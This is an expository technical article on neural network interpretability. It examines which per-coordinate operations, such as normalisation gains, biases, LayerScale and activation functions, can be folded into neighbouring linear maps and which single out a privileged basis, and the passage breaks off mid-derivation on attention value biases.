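# Per-coordinate operations in neural networks: which can be folded into linear maps and which single out a basis

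## Coordinates, changes of basis and what it means to privilege a basis

Neural networks mostly multiply vectors by matrices. Between the multiplications, they apply operations to each entry of a vector separately, such as scaling it, shifting it, or setting it to zero if it is negative. A neighbouring matrix can absorb some of these coordinatewise operations without changing the function the network computes. The operations that no neighbouring matrix can absorb tie the network to one particular set of axes. The difference matters most in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a trained network is computing, because it determines whether a single entry of a vector is worth studying on its own.

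### Layers and coordinates

A layer takes a vector x, multiplies it by a weight matrix W, adds a constant vector b (the bias) and usually passes the result through an activation function σ:

h = σ(Wx + b)

Training sets the numbers in W and b. Multiplying by W is a linear map, and adding b makes it affine. The activation function is then applied to each entry of the result separately. ReLU, the simplest in wide use, keeps positive entries and replaces negative ones with zero. GELU and SiLU, common in language models, are similar but smoother functions. Without a nonlinear function between them, two successive matrices could be multiplied into a single matrix, so the second layer would add nothing.

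The entries of h are its coordinates. Researchers who work on images often call them channels, and nearly everyone calls some of them neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) usefully reserves "neuron" for the immediate output of a coordinatewise nonlinearity and uses "unit" or "dimension" for an entry of any other vector.

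A coordinate is a measurement along an axis, and a set of axes is a basis. Some quantities don't depend on the basis. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) gives the example of mass, which stays the same if we swap the labels north and south. But rotating the axes can change a vector's first coordinate, even though the vector itself stays the same. So before asking what the first coordinate of h means, one should ask whether anything in the network depends on this choice of axes.

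### Changing the axes and undoing the change

Suppose a layer computes y = Wx, and an earlier matrix V produced x. Pick any invertible matrix A and replace V with AV, so that the layer now receives Ax. Replace W with WA⁻¹ as well. The layer then computes

(WA⁻¹)(Ax) = W(A⁻¹A)x = Wx = y

and nothing downstream can register the swap. When changes to the surrounding weights can undo the effect of A in this way, A is an allowed change of basis.

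For example, let W have rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and let x = (1, 2), so that y = Wx = (3, −1). Let A be the matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which rotates the plane by about 53 degrees. Then Ax = (−1, 2). The compensated matrix WA⁻¹ has rows (−0.2, 1.4) and (1.4, 0.2), and multiplying it by (−1, 2) gives (3, −1) again. The first coordinate of the hidden vector changed from 1 to −1, but the output stayed the same. Anyone with a theory about what that 1 represented now has an equally good network with a different number in its place. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) make the same point about a two-layer linear network, in which an individual neuron could represent any feature without changing the outputs.

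With a ReLU between the two matrices, the network computes W·ReLU(x), where x = Vs for some input s. For the hidden vector x = (−2, 1), ReLU gives (0, 1), which W maps to (1, −1). Rotating the hidden vector first gives Ax = (−2, −1), and ReLU returns (0, 0) because both coordinates are negative. Every matrix sends the zero vector to the zero vector, so neither WA⁻¹ nor any other replacement for W can produce the original output (1, −1). Adding a bias to the second layer doesn't help either. The rotation and the ReLU leave the hidden vector (0, 0) unchanged, and its output must still be (0, 0), so the bias must be zero.

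The next matrix can still undo some changes of basis after the activation function. If we swap the two coordinates of (−2, 1) before the ReLU, the result is (1, 0), which the next matrix can swap back. If we double the first coordinate instead, the next matrix can halve it. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists the changes that can be undone for the common activation functions: reordering for GELU and SiLU, and reordering plus rescaling by positive factors for ReLU. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, call the set of these changes the intertwiner group of the activation function.

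Nonlinearity alone does not privilege a basis. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes radial activation functions, which are nonlinear but multiply the whole vector z by a number that depends only on its length, so that σ(z) = f(‖z‖)z. Because a rotation preserves length, rotating z before the activation gives the same result as rotating the output, and the next matrix can reverse the rotation. The compensation failed in the ReLU example because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately and keeps or zeroes it depending on its sign.

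Brown and colleagues tested whether more training would let a network adapt to the new axes, and found that it did not. They trained a small convolutional network to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They then multiplied the first layer's values by a random rotation just before the nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained everything after it. They did the same to the second layer, and so on up the network. The damage was about as bad as if the frozen layers had kept their initial random weights, and it grew with depth.

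### The residual stream and the transformer block

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain both situations within a few steps of each other. For each token of text a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back to it. In the pre-norm design, which Ferrando and colleagues describe as the standard one in modern models, a block goes through these steps:

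1. Normalise. RMSNorm divides the vector by its root mean square; LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates first.
2. Apply the gain, a learned vector that multiplies the result coordinate by coordinate. LayerNorm usually adds a bias here too.
3. Apply a linear map.
4. Apply either a coordinatewise nonlinearity (in an MLP layer) or attention, which forms weighted averages of vectors from different token positions.
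5. Apply a second linear map, back to the width of the residual stream.
6. Add the result to the residual stream.

Everything before the addition is the branch. For an MLP layer with RMSNorm and no biases, the whole block is

x_new = x + W_out σ(W_in (g ⊙ x/RMS(x)))

where g is the gain and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Attention needs a word of its own. Its averaging weights are numbers attached to pairs of token positions, and each weight multiplies an entire vector, so within a head the averaging treats all the coordinates of that vector alike.

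Leave steps 1 and 2 out for a moment and change the basis of the residual stream. Replace x with Ax everywhere, multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by A on the left, and multiply every matrix that reads from it by A⁻¹ on the right. The block becomes

Ax + (A W_out) σ((W_in A⁻¹) Ax) = A(x + W_out σ(W_in x))

which is the old result in the new axes. The A cancels before it gets to σ, so the neurons inside the branch have exactly the values they had before. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made this the basis of their picture of the transformer: since layers touch the residual stream only through linear maps, one can rotate it by rotating every matrix that interacts with it, and the model behaves as before. They add that such a stream is unusual. Even ResNets, the image networks that made residual connections popular, apply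 activation functions on theirs. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) states the point as a proposition about an idealised class of networks: for any invertible matrix there is an equivalent network whose residual states are the old ones multiplied by it, and a generic choice mixes all the coordinates.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) took a trained transformer and multiplied a random rotation, or its transpose, into every matrix that read from or wrote to the residual stream. The test loss, about 3.02 before the rotation, changed by less than it differs between two training runs with different random seeds. They had first simplified the normalisation, though, so that it worked identically in any orthonormal basis.

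### Privileged by the architecture, or merely aligned

A basis is privileged when the architecture singles it out by allowing few changes of basis at that point in the network, apart from reordering and rescaling the axes. The vector of neuron values in an MLP layer has a privileged basis because of the activation function. The residual stream has none, by the argument above. We can tell whether a basis is privileged from the network's equations, without looking at trained weights. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues went through the variables of the transformer and marked only the tokens, attention patterns and MLP activations as having privileged bases. They marked the residual stream, queries, keys and values as having none.

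A trained network is basis-aligned if its features, or its unusually large activations, are observed to lie along the coordinate axes. An architecture that privileges a basis may encourage this alignment but does not guarantee it, and alignment can also occur when the architecture privileges no basis.

The neurons of an MLP layer form a privileged basis, but features often don't line up with them, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They explain this by superposition, in which a network can store more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles, so that one neuron responds to several unrelated features. Privilege also doesn't make the axes the same from one network to the next. Brown and colleagues compared networks trained from different random starting points, matched up their neurons as well as any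 reordering allowed, and found that the match hardly improved as the networks got wider. At most widths, two trained networks matched each other worse than two untrained ones.

In the residual stream, by contrast, representations partly align with the coordinate basis even though the equations do not privilege it. In trained transformers, a few residual coordinates carry values far larger than the rest. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports a subtler form of alignment, in which similar tuning patterns recur along individual residual coordinates in independently trained models. It suggests that some of these coordinates receive most of their input from a handful of MLP neurons and inherit those neurons' tuning, but leaves testing this to future work.

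The literature uses "privileged basis" for both a property of the architecture and a property of trained activations, which causes a lot of confusion. Elhage and colleagues (2022) used the term to mean that something in the architecture, such as an activation function, makes the axes special. The 2023 paper starts with the same meaning, but then offers a statistic computed on a trained model's activations as a way to detect "a privileged basis". *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) says that training "induces" one. Taken literally, that would mean training altered which changes of basis the equations permit, but the paper describes a set of coordinate axes whose statistics differ from the rest after training, which is better called basis alignment.

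Before trying to interpret individual neurons, researchers need to know whether the architecture privileges the neuron basis. Finding out what a neuron responds to takes a lot of labour, and if the basis is arbitrary, the neuron's direction is no more promising than any other. Elhage and colleagues argue in the superposition paper that it makes sense to ask whether neurons are interpretable only if the basis is privileged, though a privileged basis doesn't guarantee that they are. Their example of a representation without a privileged basis is word embeddings. Researchers study these by constructing directions, for instance by subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman", rather than by inspecting individual coordinates.

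Godfrey and colleagues found some experimental support for this in image networks. Earlier work had shown that individual neurons match human concepts more often than random combinations of neurons do. Godfrey and colleagues counted interpretable units while gradually rotating the basis, first in an ordinary ResNet-50, then in two networks with no activation function at the point of measurement. In those two networks, rotating away from the coordinate axes did not reduce interpretability, so the axes lost their advantage where the theory predicts they should. The evidence is limited to three networks and one measure, and Godfrey and colleagues claim only a possible justification for studying single neurons.

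### The operations in question

Real architectures have many more coordinatewise elements than the activation function. These are the ones that need a verdict:

| Element | What it does to coordinate zᵢ | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | multiplies it by a learned number gᵢ | after the division in RMSNorm or LayerNorm |
| LayerScale | multiplies it by a learned number λᵢ | on a branch's output, just before the addition |
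| ReZero scalar | multiplies it by a learned number α, the same for every i | on a branch's output, just before the addition |
| Bias | adds a learned number bᵢ | after a linear map or a normalisation |
| Gate | multiplies it by a number computed from the input | inside gated MLP layers, among other places |
| Activation function | replaces it with σ(zᵢ) | between two linear maps |
| Routing score | uses it as the score of one expert, to choose which experts run and how much each contributes | in mixture-of-experts layers, where only a few of many subnetworks (experts) process each token |

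From the middle column, it is hard to see why any of these operations should differ in kind from the others. ReLU fits the pattern of the first row, since it multiplies each coordinate by 1 or 0. A gain also seems to fail the test that ReLU failed. Applied to the vector (1, 2) from the first example, the gain (2, 1) gives (2, 2). If we rotate the vector first, it becomes (−1, 2), the gain turns that into (−2, 2), and rotating back gives (0.4, 2.8) instead of (2, 2).

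On that evidence, a gain depends on the axes, and Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) treat it that way. They call LayerNorm the one notable basis-dependent operation in a standard transformer's forward pass, and they replaced its vector of gains with a single number before rotating their model. Yet the *Mathematical Framework*, which shares two authors with that paper, had already said that everything in LayerNorm except the division, including the gains, can be folded into the adjacent weights. Where a gain sits in the network also seems to matter. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) study scaling adapters, which are learned multipliers that engineers add to a trained network to adapt it to a new task. In *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, an unrefereed technical report written with an AI model, they prove that the activation function determines whether such a multiplier can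 be folded into the weights before it.

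## The criterion: fold first, then ask which changes of basis remain

The disagreement about gains is smaller than it looks. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah considered the gain vector by itself, whereas the *Mathematical Framework* considered it together with the matrix applied after it, and that pair can be adjusted to compensate for any rotation. To find out whether the function the network computes depends on a choice of axes, we should consider the pair, because the gain and the matrix are separate only in the code.

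### The two steps

This suggests a test in two steps:

1. Fold every operation that is affine for fixed parameters and has a free linear map beside it.
2. Find the allowed changes of basis at the site that remains. The axes are privileged to the degree that only monomial matrices survive, meaning matrices with exactly one non-zero entry in each row and each column, which reorder and rescale the axes but never mix them.

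The condition "affine for fixed parameters" holds for a gain but not for a ReLU. After training, a gain multiplies every input by the same diagonal matrix. A ReLU multiplies each coordinate by 1 or 0 depending on the input, so no single matrix can replace it.

A linear map is free if its entries can take any values. A matrix is not free if the architecture keeps it diagonal or makes it share entries with another matrix in the network. If several matrices take the same vector as input, each must absorb the operation. A skip connection that copies the vector onward also takes it as input, but has no entries that could absorb the operation.

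The folding itself is one line of algebra. If a gain g and a bias b act on z, and a matrix W with its own bias c reads the result, then

W(g ⊙ z + b) + c = (W diag(g)) z + (Wb + c)

so we multiply the j-th column of W by gⱼ, add Wb to the bias, and delete the gain and the old bias. If a free matrix also stands in front of the gain, we could multiply its rows by g instead. The two choices leave hidden vectors that differ by the diagonal matrix diag(g). As long as no gain is zero, that is itself an allowed change of basis, so both lead to the same verdict.

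The folding step comes from the *Mathematical Framework*, and the search for allowed changes of basis follows the symmetry calculations of Godfrey and colleagues. The combined test is a synthesis of the two, and neither work states it as a result.

A layer that only adds 1 to every coordinate shows why folding has to come first. If we skip the folding and look for matrices A and B such that Ax + **1** = B(x + **1**) for every x, where **1** is the vector of ones, we find that B must equal A and that every row of A must sum to 1. In two dimensions, the only rotation that meets these conditions is the identity. Adding a constant would therefore appear to single out the axes about as strongly as a ReLU does, even though the next layer's bias could have absorbed it.

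### The intertwiner group

Suppose the folding is done and a coordinatewise function σ remains between two linear maps. We apply an invertible matrix A to the vector before σ. The next linear map can undo this if the effect after σ is also an invertible matrix. Godfrey and colleagues define the intertwiner group of σ as the set of all invertible A for which some invertible B satisfies

σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x.

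We then compensate as in the linear case, multiplying the earlier weights and bias by A, but we multiply the next matrix by B⁻¹ instead of A⁻¹. Godfrey and colleagues repeat this layer by layer to prove that the function stays the same in networks of any depth.

Applying the equation to the basis vector eⱼ, which has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, gives the j-th column of σ(A) = Bσ(I), where I is the identity matrix and σ acts on each entry. If σ(I) is invertible, B must be σ(A)σ(I)⁻¹. For ReLU, σ(I) = I, so B is A with its negative entries set to zero.

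These are some of the groups they calculate:

| σ(x) | Allowed A | Matching B |
|---|---|---|
| x (identity) | every invertible matrix | A |
| sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) | permutations only | A |
| ReLU, and Leaky ReLU | a permutation times a diagonal matrix with positive entries | A |
| xᵈ, with d at least 2 | a permutation times a diagonal matrix with non-zero entries | A with every entry raised to the power d |

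The last row shows why the definition needs two matrices. If σ squares its input and we multiply a coordinate by −3, the output grows by a factor of 9, and the next layer has to divide by 9.

Below the identity, every group in the table consists of monomial matrices. Godfrey and colleagues prove that this holds for any coordinatewise σ that is differentiable except at finitely many points and whose slope is not constant. Differentiate the i-th coordinate of both sides with respect to xⱼ:

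σ′(Σₖ aᵢₖxₖ) · aᵢⱼ = bᵢⱼ · σ′(xⱼ)

The right side depends on xⱼ alone. If row i of A had a second non-zero entry aᵢₖ, varying xₖ with xⱼ fixed would take the argument of σ′ on the left through every real number without changing the right side, so the slope of σ would be constant. The slope of σ is not constant, so each row has one non-zero entry, and since A is invertible, so does each column.

For any such activation, then, we only need to find which rescalings of the axes remain, meaning the numbers a for which some b satisfies σ(ax) = bσ(x) for all x. GELU is xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, so rescaling it would require Φ(ax) = cΦ(x) for some constant c. A negative a is impossible because the left side would fall as x grows while the right side rose. For positive a, both probabilities approach 1 as x grows, so c = 1 and hence a = 1. The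 only changes of basis that remain for GELU are therefore permutations.

In *Relative Representations*, García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues (2024) describe the groups of ReLU, GELU and sigmoid together as permutations times diagonal matrices. All their symmetries have this form, but for GELU and sigmoid the diagonal matrix can only be the identity. The uneven rescalings that the paper aims to cancel are therefore exact symmetries only for ReLU. For GELU they are approximate at best. With standard normal inputs, Godfrey and colleagues put the typical gap between GELU(ax) and a·GELU(x) at about 0.127a when a is large.

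### The ReLU case, from three kinds of input

ReLU is simple enough that we can find its group without calculus. Suppose ReLU(Ax) = B·ReLU(x) for every x.

When x = eⱼ, the right side is the j-th column of B, because ReLU leaves eⱼ unchanged. The left side is the j-th column of A with any negative entries replaced by zero.

Now take x = −eⱼ. ReLU turns it into the zero vector, so the right side is zero. The left side is the ReLU of minus the j-th column of A, which is zero only if that column has no negative entries. So A has no negative entries, and the previous step then gives B = A.

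Finally take x = eᵢ − t·eⱼ, with i different from j and t any number above 0. ReLU removes the negative coordinate and leaves eᵢ, so the right side is the i-th column of A. In row k the equation becomes

max(0, aₖᵢ − t·aₖⱼ) = aₖᵢ for all t > 0.

If aₖᵢ and aₖⱼ were both positive, the left side would be smaller than the right. Therefore no row has two non-zero entries. An invertible matrix has no row or column of zeros, so each row and each column has exactly one positive entry.

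Conversely, every matrix of this form works, because ReLU(ax) = a·ReLU(x) when a is positive, and ReLU applies the same function to every coordinate, so reordering the coordinates before or after it gives the same result.

Godfrey and colleagues also show that we can recover the axes knowing only the group of basis changes that ReLU allows, which gives "singles out" an exact meaning. Every matrix in this group maps the set of rays from the origin along the positive axes onto itself. Suppose another finite set of rays had the same property, and one of its rays pointed along a vector with more than one non-zero coordinate. Stretching one of those coordinates by different amounts would produce infinitely many different rays, which a finite set cannot contain. So every ray in such a set lies along a coordinate axis, in the positive or negative direction.

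The same freedom makes the units along each axis arbitrary, so we can't meaningfully say that one ReLU neuron fires more strongly than another until we fix a scale for each.

### A gain under rotation

A diagonal gain seems to pose a problem, because the order of a gain and a rotation matters, as we saw with the gain (2, 1). If an allowed change of basis had to commute with everything at the site, a gain would rule out most rotations, and a normalisation layer with a learned gain would single out its axes just as an activation function does.

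To see what happens, write the gain (2, 1) as the diagonal matrix G and rotate the axes by 45 degrees with the matrix R, whose rows are (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71) after rounding. In the new axes, the same operation is

RGR⁻¹, with rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5).

Rotating the other way makes the off-diagonal entries −0.5. Either way, the gain has become a full matrix, so each output coordinate depends on both input coordinates, and no vector of two gains can reproduce that. The objection is correct up to this point.

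But suppose the matrix W with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) multiplies the output of the gain. The vector (1, 2) becomes (2, 2) after the gain, and W maps that to (4, 0). In the rotated network, the hidden vector is (−0.71, 2.12). We remove the gain and replace W with WGR⁻¹, which has rows (0.71, 2.12) and (2.12, 0.71). Applied to (−0.71, 2.12), it gives (4, 0) again. W was already a full matrix, so it can absorb the off-diagonal entries without getting any larger.

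The definition of the intertwiner group gives the same answer in general, because it does not require A to commute with G. When f(x) = Gx and all the gains are non-zero, every invertible A has a matching B, namely GAG⁻¹, so the group contains all invertible matrices, just as it does for the identity function. If a gain is zero, G has no inverse, but it can still be folded into W, where it sets the corresponding column to zero.

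Someone who wants to rotate a real model has to fold the gain first, because the model's code stores the gain as n numbers, and the rotated gain needs n². The objection holds only where there is no free matrix next to the gain to absorb it.

We can now also explain why the activation function mattered for Li, Yang and colleagues' scaling adapters. A multiplier after an activation always folds forward into a free matrix. To fold it backward, into the weights before the activation, we have to move it through σ, which works only if the rescaling belongs to σ's intertwiner group. Any positive multiplier passes through a ReLU, but only a multiplier of 1 passes through a GELU.

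### Sign flips, and what else may change

The table allows only permutations for the sigmoid. A sign flip would need a number b with sigmoid(−x) = b·sigmoid(x). At x = 0 both sigmoids equal ½, so b would have to be 1, but the sigmoid of −x is not the sigmoid of x. And yet

sigmoid(−x) = 1 − sigmoid(x).

A neuron that computes sigmoid(2x + 1) and feeds into the next layer with weight 3 contributes 3·sigmoid(2x + 1), which equals 3 − 3·sigmoid(−2x − 1). So we can reverse the signs of its bias and its incoming and outgoing weights, and add 3 to the next layer's bias, without changing the network's function. The purely linear definition excludes this change because it allows no constant on the right-hand side.

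That exclusion is hard to defend. Since tanh(x) = 2·sigmoid(2x) − 1, adjusting the neighbouring weights and biases turns a sigmoid network into a tanh network. Yet the linear definition allows sign flips for tanh, because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), and forbids them for sigmoid, although the two functions differ only by operations that fold. *Expand-and-Cluster* (2023), a paper on recovering a network's weights from its inputs and outputs, treats the sigmoid as an odd function plus a constant that the next layer's biases can absorb.

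The remedy is to let the biases change along with the weights, and to look for pairs that satisfy

σ(Ax + d) = Bσ(x) + c

with constant vectors d and c. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, build a constant into their definition from the start. For them, a symmetry of an activation is a weighted sum of stretched and shifted copies of it that adds up to a constant. The sigmoid qualifies because sigmoid(t) + sigmoid(−t) = 1.

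The extra freedom allows even more changes for the sine function, which some networks use as an activation. Since sin(π − z) = sin(z), we can reverse the sign of a neuron's incoming weights and its bias, add π to the bias, and leave the next layer unchanged. *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024) gives the general rule, in which the bias may also shift by any multiple of 2π.

Letting the biases change can allow additional sign flips, but not rotations or any other mixing of coordinates. When we differentiate the wider equation, c disappears and d only shifts the point at which we evaluate the slope on the left. The rest of the argument is unchanged, so A is still monomial.

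This repair doesn't work for GELU. Flipping the sign of its input gives GELU(−x) = GELU(x) − x, and a bias can't absorb the remainder because it is linear in x rather than constant. Vlačić and Bölcskei mention symmetries with a linear remainder but leave them outside their theory. In *Expand-and-Cluster*, other neurons in the same layer must cancel the remainder by contributing the opposite linear term. Whether a network has such neurons depends on its weights, so the architecture alone doesn't guarantee that the flip preserves the network's function.

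Other changes preserve the function but alter the number of neurons, so they are not changes of basis. Vlačić and Bölcskei's example is the ReLU clipped at 1, where one neuron equals the sum of two: ρ(t) = ½ρ(2t) + ½ρ(2t − 1). Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, catalogue such changes for networks with one hidden layer, including adding neurons that cancel each other and replacing one neuron with several that sum to it. They prove that every change in the catalogue adds, duplicates or rescales features in the hidden values, or reverses one of these operations. None of these operations replaces two neurons' outputs with rotated mixtures of them. The overall geometry of the representation can still change a great deal. They construct networks that compute exactly the same function but whose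 hidden representations have nearly uncorrelated patterns of similarity between inputs. Privileged axes therefore don't guarantee that a network's function determines its representation.

For tanh, a rotation can't be undone even by rearranging the whole network. Vlačić and Bölcskei prove that any two feed-forward tanh networks that compute the same function, and have no neurons disconnected from the output, are related through the symmetries of tanh. This result requires the networks to agree on every possible input. If they only have to agree on a particular dataset, more changes may be possible. For instance, when every input to a layer of ReLUs is positive, the ReLUs do nothing on that data, and the next matrix can undo a small rotation that keeps all the inputs positive. The intertwiner group includes only the changes an architecture allows for all weights and inputs, so a particular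 network on particular data may allow more.

### How much freedom remains

Several cases fall between "any invertible matrix" and "permutations only". The second column of this table shows how many numbers we can vary continuously when the vector has n coordinates.

| Changes that survive | Continuous freedom | Where it occurs | What is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All invertible matrices | n² | between two free linear maps | no directions, lengths or angles |
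| Orthogonal matrices | n(n − 1)/2 | radial activation functions; the division in RMSNorm | lengths and angles |
| Rotations inside fixed blocks of k coordinates | n(k − 1)/2 | a radial activation applied to each block separately | which coordinates belong together |
| Monomial matrices with positive entries | n | ReLU | the axes, but not the units along them |
| Permutations only | 0 | GELU | the axes and their units |

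For a vector of 4,096 coordinates, the counts are about 16.8 million, 8.4 million, 2,048 if the blocks are pairs, 4,096 and zero.

How privileged the individual axes are depends on whether the surviving matrices mix coordinates, and the size of the group is a poor guide to that. Monomial matrices have twice as many free parameters as pair rotations, but each one only rescales an axis that stays where it was. Pair rotations leave the individual axes less privileged because they can turn the two axes in a pair to any angle. Neither coordinate then means anything by itself, although the plane they span does.

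For the same reason, the cases can't be ordered so that each contains the one before. Doubling one coordinate is a monomial change but not an orthogonal one, while a 45-degree rotation is orthogonal but not monomial. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys ways to compare the representations of two networks and places permutations inside the orthogonal matrices, and those inside the invertible ones. That nesting of the main groups is correct, but it doesn't include ReLU's uneven rescalings as a separate group.

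*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) comes closer to a classification by component, assigning orthogonal matrices to RMSNorm and invertible matrices to linear layers. It also includes "semi-permutations", which allow sparse, weighted mixing of dimensions. The proof above rules out even sparse mixing for an invertible change of basis at a ReLU.

Researchers also disagree about which group to use when the architecture allows every invertible matrix. According to Klabunde and colleagues, Raghu and colleagues argued that a similarity measure should ignore all invertible changes, because a linear layer directly afterwards could undo any of them. Kornblith and colleagues replied that such changes affect training, and that orthogonal matrices are the better choice. They added that with more neurons than data points, a measure that ignored every invertible change would treat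 all full-rank representations as the same. The criterion concerns what a finished network can compute, and Raghu's argument settles that question. Kornblith's point about training is compatible with this, since two sets of weights can compute the same function and still learn differently in further training.

### Unfoldable does not mean axis-bound

An operation that can be folded into a linear map cannot single out axes, because nothing is left of it at that site after folding. Some operations that cannot be folded also do not single out axes, such as the radial activation functions described earlier and the division in RMSNorm. Every rotation is still an allowed change of basis with that division, but no matrix can do the division for every input, because doubling the input doubles a matrix's output and leaves the division's result unchanged.

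A linear operation can also single out a basis if it can't be folded. Suppose a gain of (2, 1) has no unconstrained linear map next to it that could absorb it. Rotating the basis by 45 degrees would turn the gain into a full matrix, which the architecture has no place for. A gain of (2, 2) in the same position couldn't be folded either, but it doesn't distinguish one axis from the other, because it multiplies the whole vector by 2 and so commutes with every matrix.

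## Gains, scalars and biases that fold exactly

Most learned multipliers and constants in real networks can be folded into a free matrix next to them. The algebra is short, but finding the right matrix takes care. A normalisation gain folds into the matrices after it, while LayerScale can only fold into the one before it. One of the biases in attention usually has no effect, so it needs no matrix.

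### Normalisation gains and biases

LayerNorm ends by multiplying the normalised vector z by a gain g and adding a bias β. The folding rule from the previous section lets the next linear layer, with matrix W and bias b, absorb both by changing its matrix to W diag(g) and its bias to Wβ + b.

For example, LayerNorm turns the vector (1, 7) into z = (−1, 1) by subtracting the mean, 4, and dividing the resulting deviations, −3 and 3, by their root mean square, 3. With gain (2, 0.5) and bias β = (3, 0.5), the linear layer receives (1, 1). If W has rows (1, 2) and (3, −1) and b = (1, 0), the layer outputs (3, 2) + (1, 0) = (4, 2).

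To fold, we multiply the first column of W by 2 and the second by 0.5, which gives rows (2, 1) and (6, −0.5). The new bias is Wβ + b = (4, 8.5) + (1, 0) = (5, 8.5). Applying the new matrix directly to z gives (−1, −6.5), and adding the new bias gives (4, 2) again.

The folded network passes on (−1, 1) where the original passed on (1, 1), so every matrix that reads this vector has to absorb the gain and bias. An attention layer has three such matrices, which compute the queries, keys and values. A gated MLP has two, usually called the gate and up projections. If we folded the gain into the query and key matrices but forgot the value matrix, attention would compute the right averaging weights but average the wrong vectors. The unembedding matrix, which turns the final residual vector into a score for each possible next token, can also absorb the gain of the normalisation before it, provided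 it doesn't share its weights with the embedding matrix.

If a matrix has no bias, we have to add one to hold Wβ. For models such as GPT-Neo, whose query, key and value maps have no biases, the *transformer_lens.weight_processing* module of the interpretability library TransformerLens first creates biases of zero and then folds Wβ into them. RMSNorm usually has no β, so folding it changes only the columns of the matrices.

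Ferrando and colleagues write all of LayerNorm except β as one matrix, which they fold into the next layer. This matrix combines the gain, the subtraction of the mean and the factor 1/σ(z), where σ(z) is the standard deviation of the coordinates. They treat σ(z) as a constant, but it varies with the input. A fixed weight matrix can therefore absorb the gain and the subtraction, which are linear, but the division by σ(z) must remain a separate step.

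### LayerScale and ReZero

Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2021), in *Going deeper with Image Transformers*, introduced LayerScale, which multiplies the output of a branch by a learned vector λ just before the addition to the residual stream. Each block has one such vector for its attention branch and another for its MLP branch. Both branches end with a linear layer, so we can write F(x) = W_out h + b_out, where h is the vector of neuron values or the combined output of the attention heads. Then

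x + λ ⊙ F(x) = x + (diag(λ) W_out) h + λ ⊙ b_out.

We can remove LayerScale by multiplying the i-th row of W_out and the i-th entry of b_out by λᵢ. Touvron and colleagues note that the added weights don't change the architecture's expressive power, since the preceding matrix can absorb them. They added LayerScale to make deep networks easier to train.

LayerScale can't be folded into the next layer the way a normalisation gain can. That layer's input is the sum x + λ ⊙ F(x), so rescaling the layer's columns would rescale x along with the branch output.

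We have to fold λ before rotating the residual stream, as with a normalisation gain. The rotation A then changes the output matrix from diag(λ) W_out to A diag(λ) W_out, and the output bias from λ ⊙ b_out to A(λ ⊙ b_out).

ReZero uses a single learned number instead of a vector. In *ReZero is All You Need* (2020), each layer computes

x_new = x + αF(x)

with its own α, which starts at zero. We can fold α by multiplying every entry of W_out and b_out by it. But for the question of axes we don't need to. Like the gain of (2, 2) in the previous section, α multiplies the whole vector by one number, so it would not privilege a basis even if no matrix could absorb it.

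A fold can be exact without being reversible. When α is zero, its starting value, folding it into W_out produces a matrix of zeros. The layer still computes the same function, but we cannot recover the original W_out from the folded weights. A zero entry in a gain or in λ has the same effect on one column or one row.

### Biases move with the axes

Suppose a layer computes h = Wx + b and we want it to produce Ah instead. We replace W with AW and b with Ab. Ab is still a list of n numbers, so the architecture can store it as a bias. A learned bias therefore can't tie the network to its axes, even if we don't fold it into another parameter. A gain can if it has no free matrix beside it, because a rotated gain is generally not diagonal and so can't be stored as a gain.

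A bias singles out a point, the layer's output when x is zero. Changing the axes changes the coordinates of that point without making any direction special. A bias of (1, 0) lies along the first axis, but after a 45-degree rotation it becomes (0.71, 0.71), and the network works equally well. The layer in the previous section that added 1 to every coordinate seemed to depend on the axes only because its constant was fixed. If the constant had been learned, we could have rotated it with everything else.

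Attention gives a practical example. For each token, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value, each with its own matrix and often its own bias. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score. Softmax exponentiates each of a query's scores and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The head then uses these weights to average the values.

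Attention scores depend only on the dot products of queries and keys, so we can multiply every query by an invertible matrix S as long as we multiply every key by the transpose of S⁻¹. Morrow (2026) shows in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* that the scores stay the same only if the biases change too. The query bias b_Q must become Sb_Q, and the key bias must be multiplied by the transpose of S⁻¹. If we transform only the weight matrices, the terms that multiply a bias by the other token's vector change. If we also transform both biases, any invertible S preserves the scores, so neither bias restricts the choice of axes.

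### Value biases pass through attention

The value bias b_V adds the same vector to the value of every token. If the weights for one query are a₁, a₂ and so on, the head's output is

Σⱼ aⱼ(W_V xⱼ + b_V) = Σⱼ aⱼW_V xⱼ + b_V,

because the weights sum to one. With weights 0.7 and 0.3, for instance, the average of 3 and 5 is 3.6. Adding 2 to both numbers makes the average 5.6, and it would rise by exactly 2 for any other weights as well.

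Next, the head's output matrix W_O multiplies this result, and the layer adds up the heads and its output bias b_O. All the value biases therefore fold into one new output bias:

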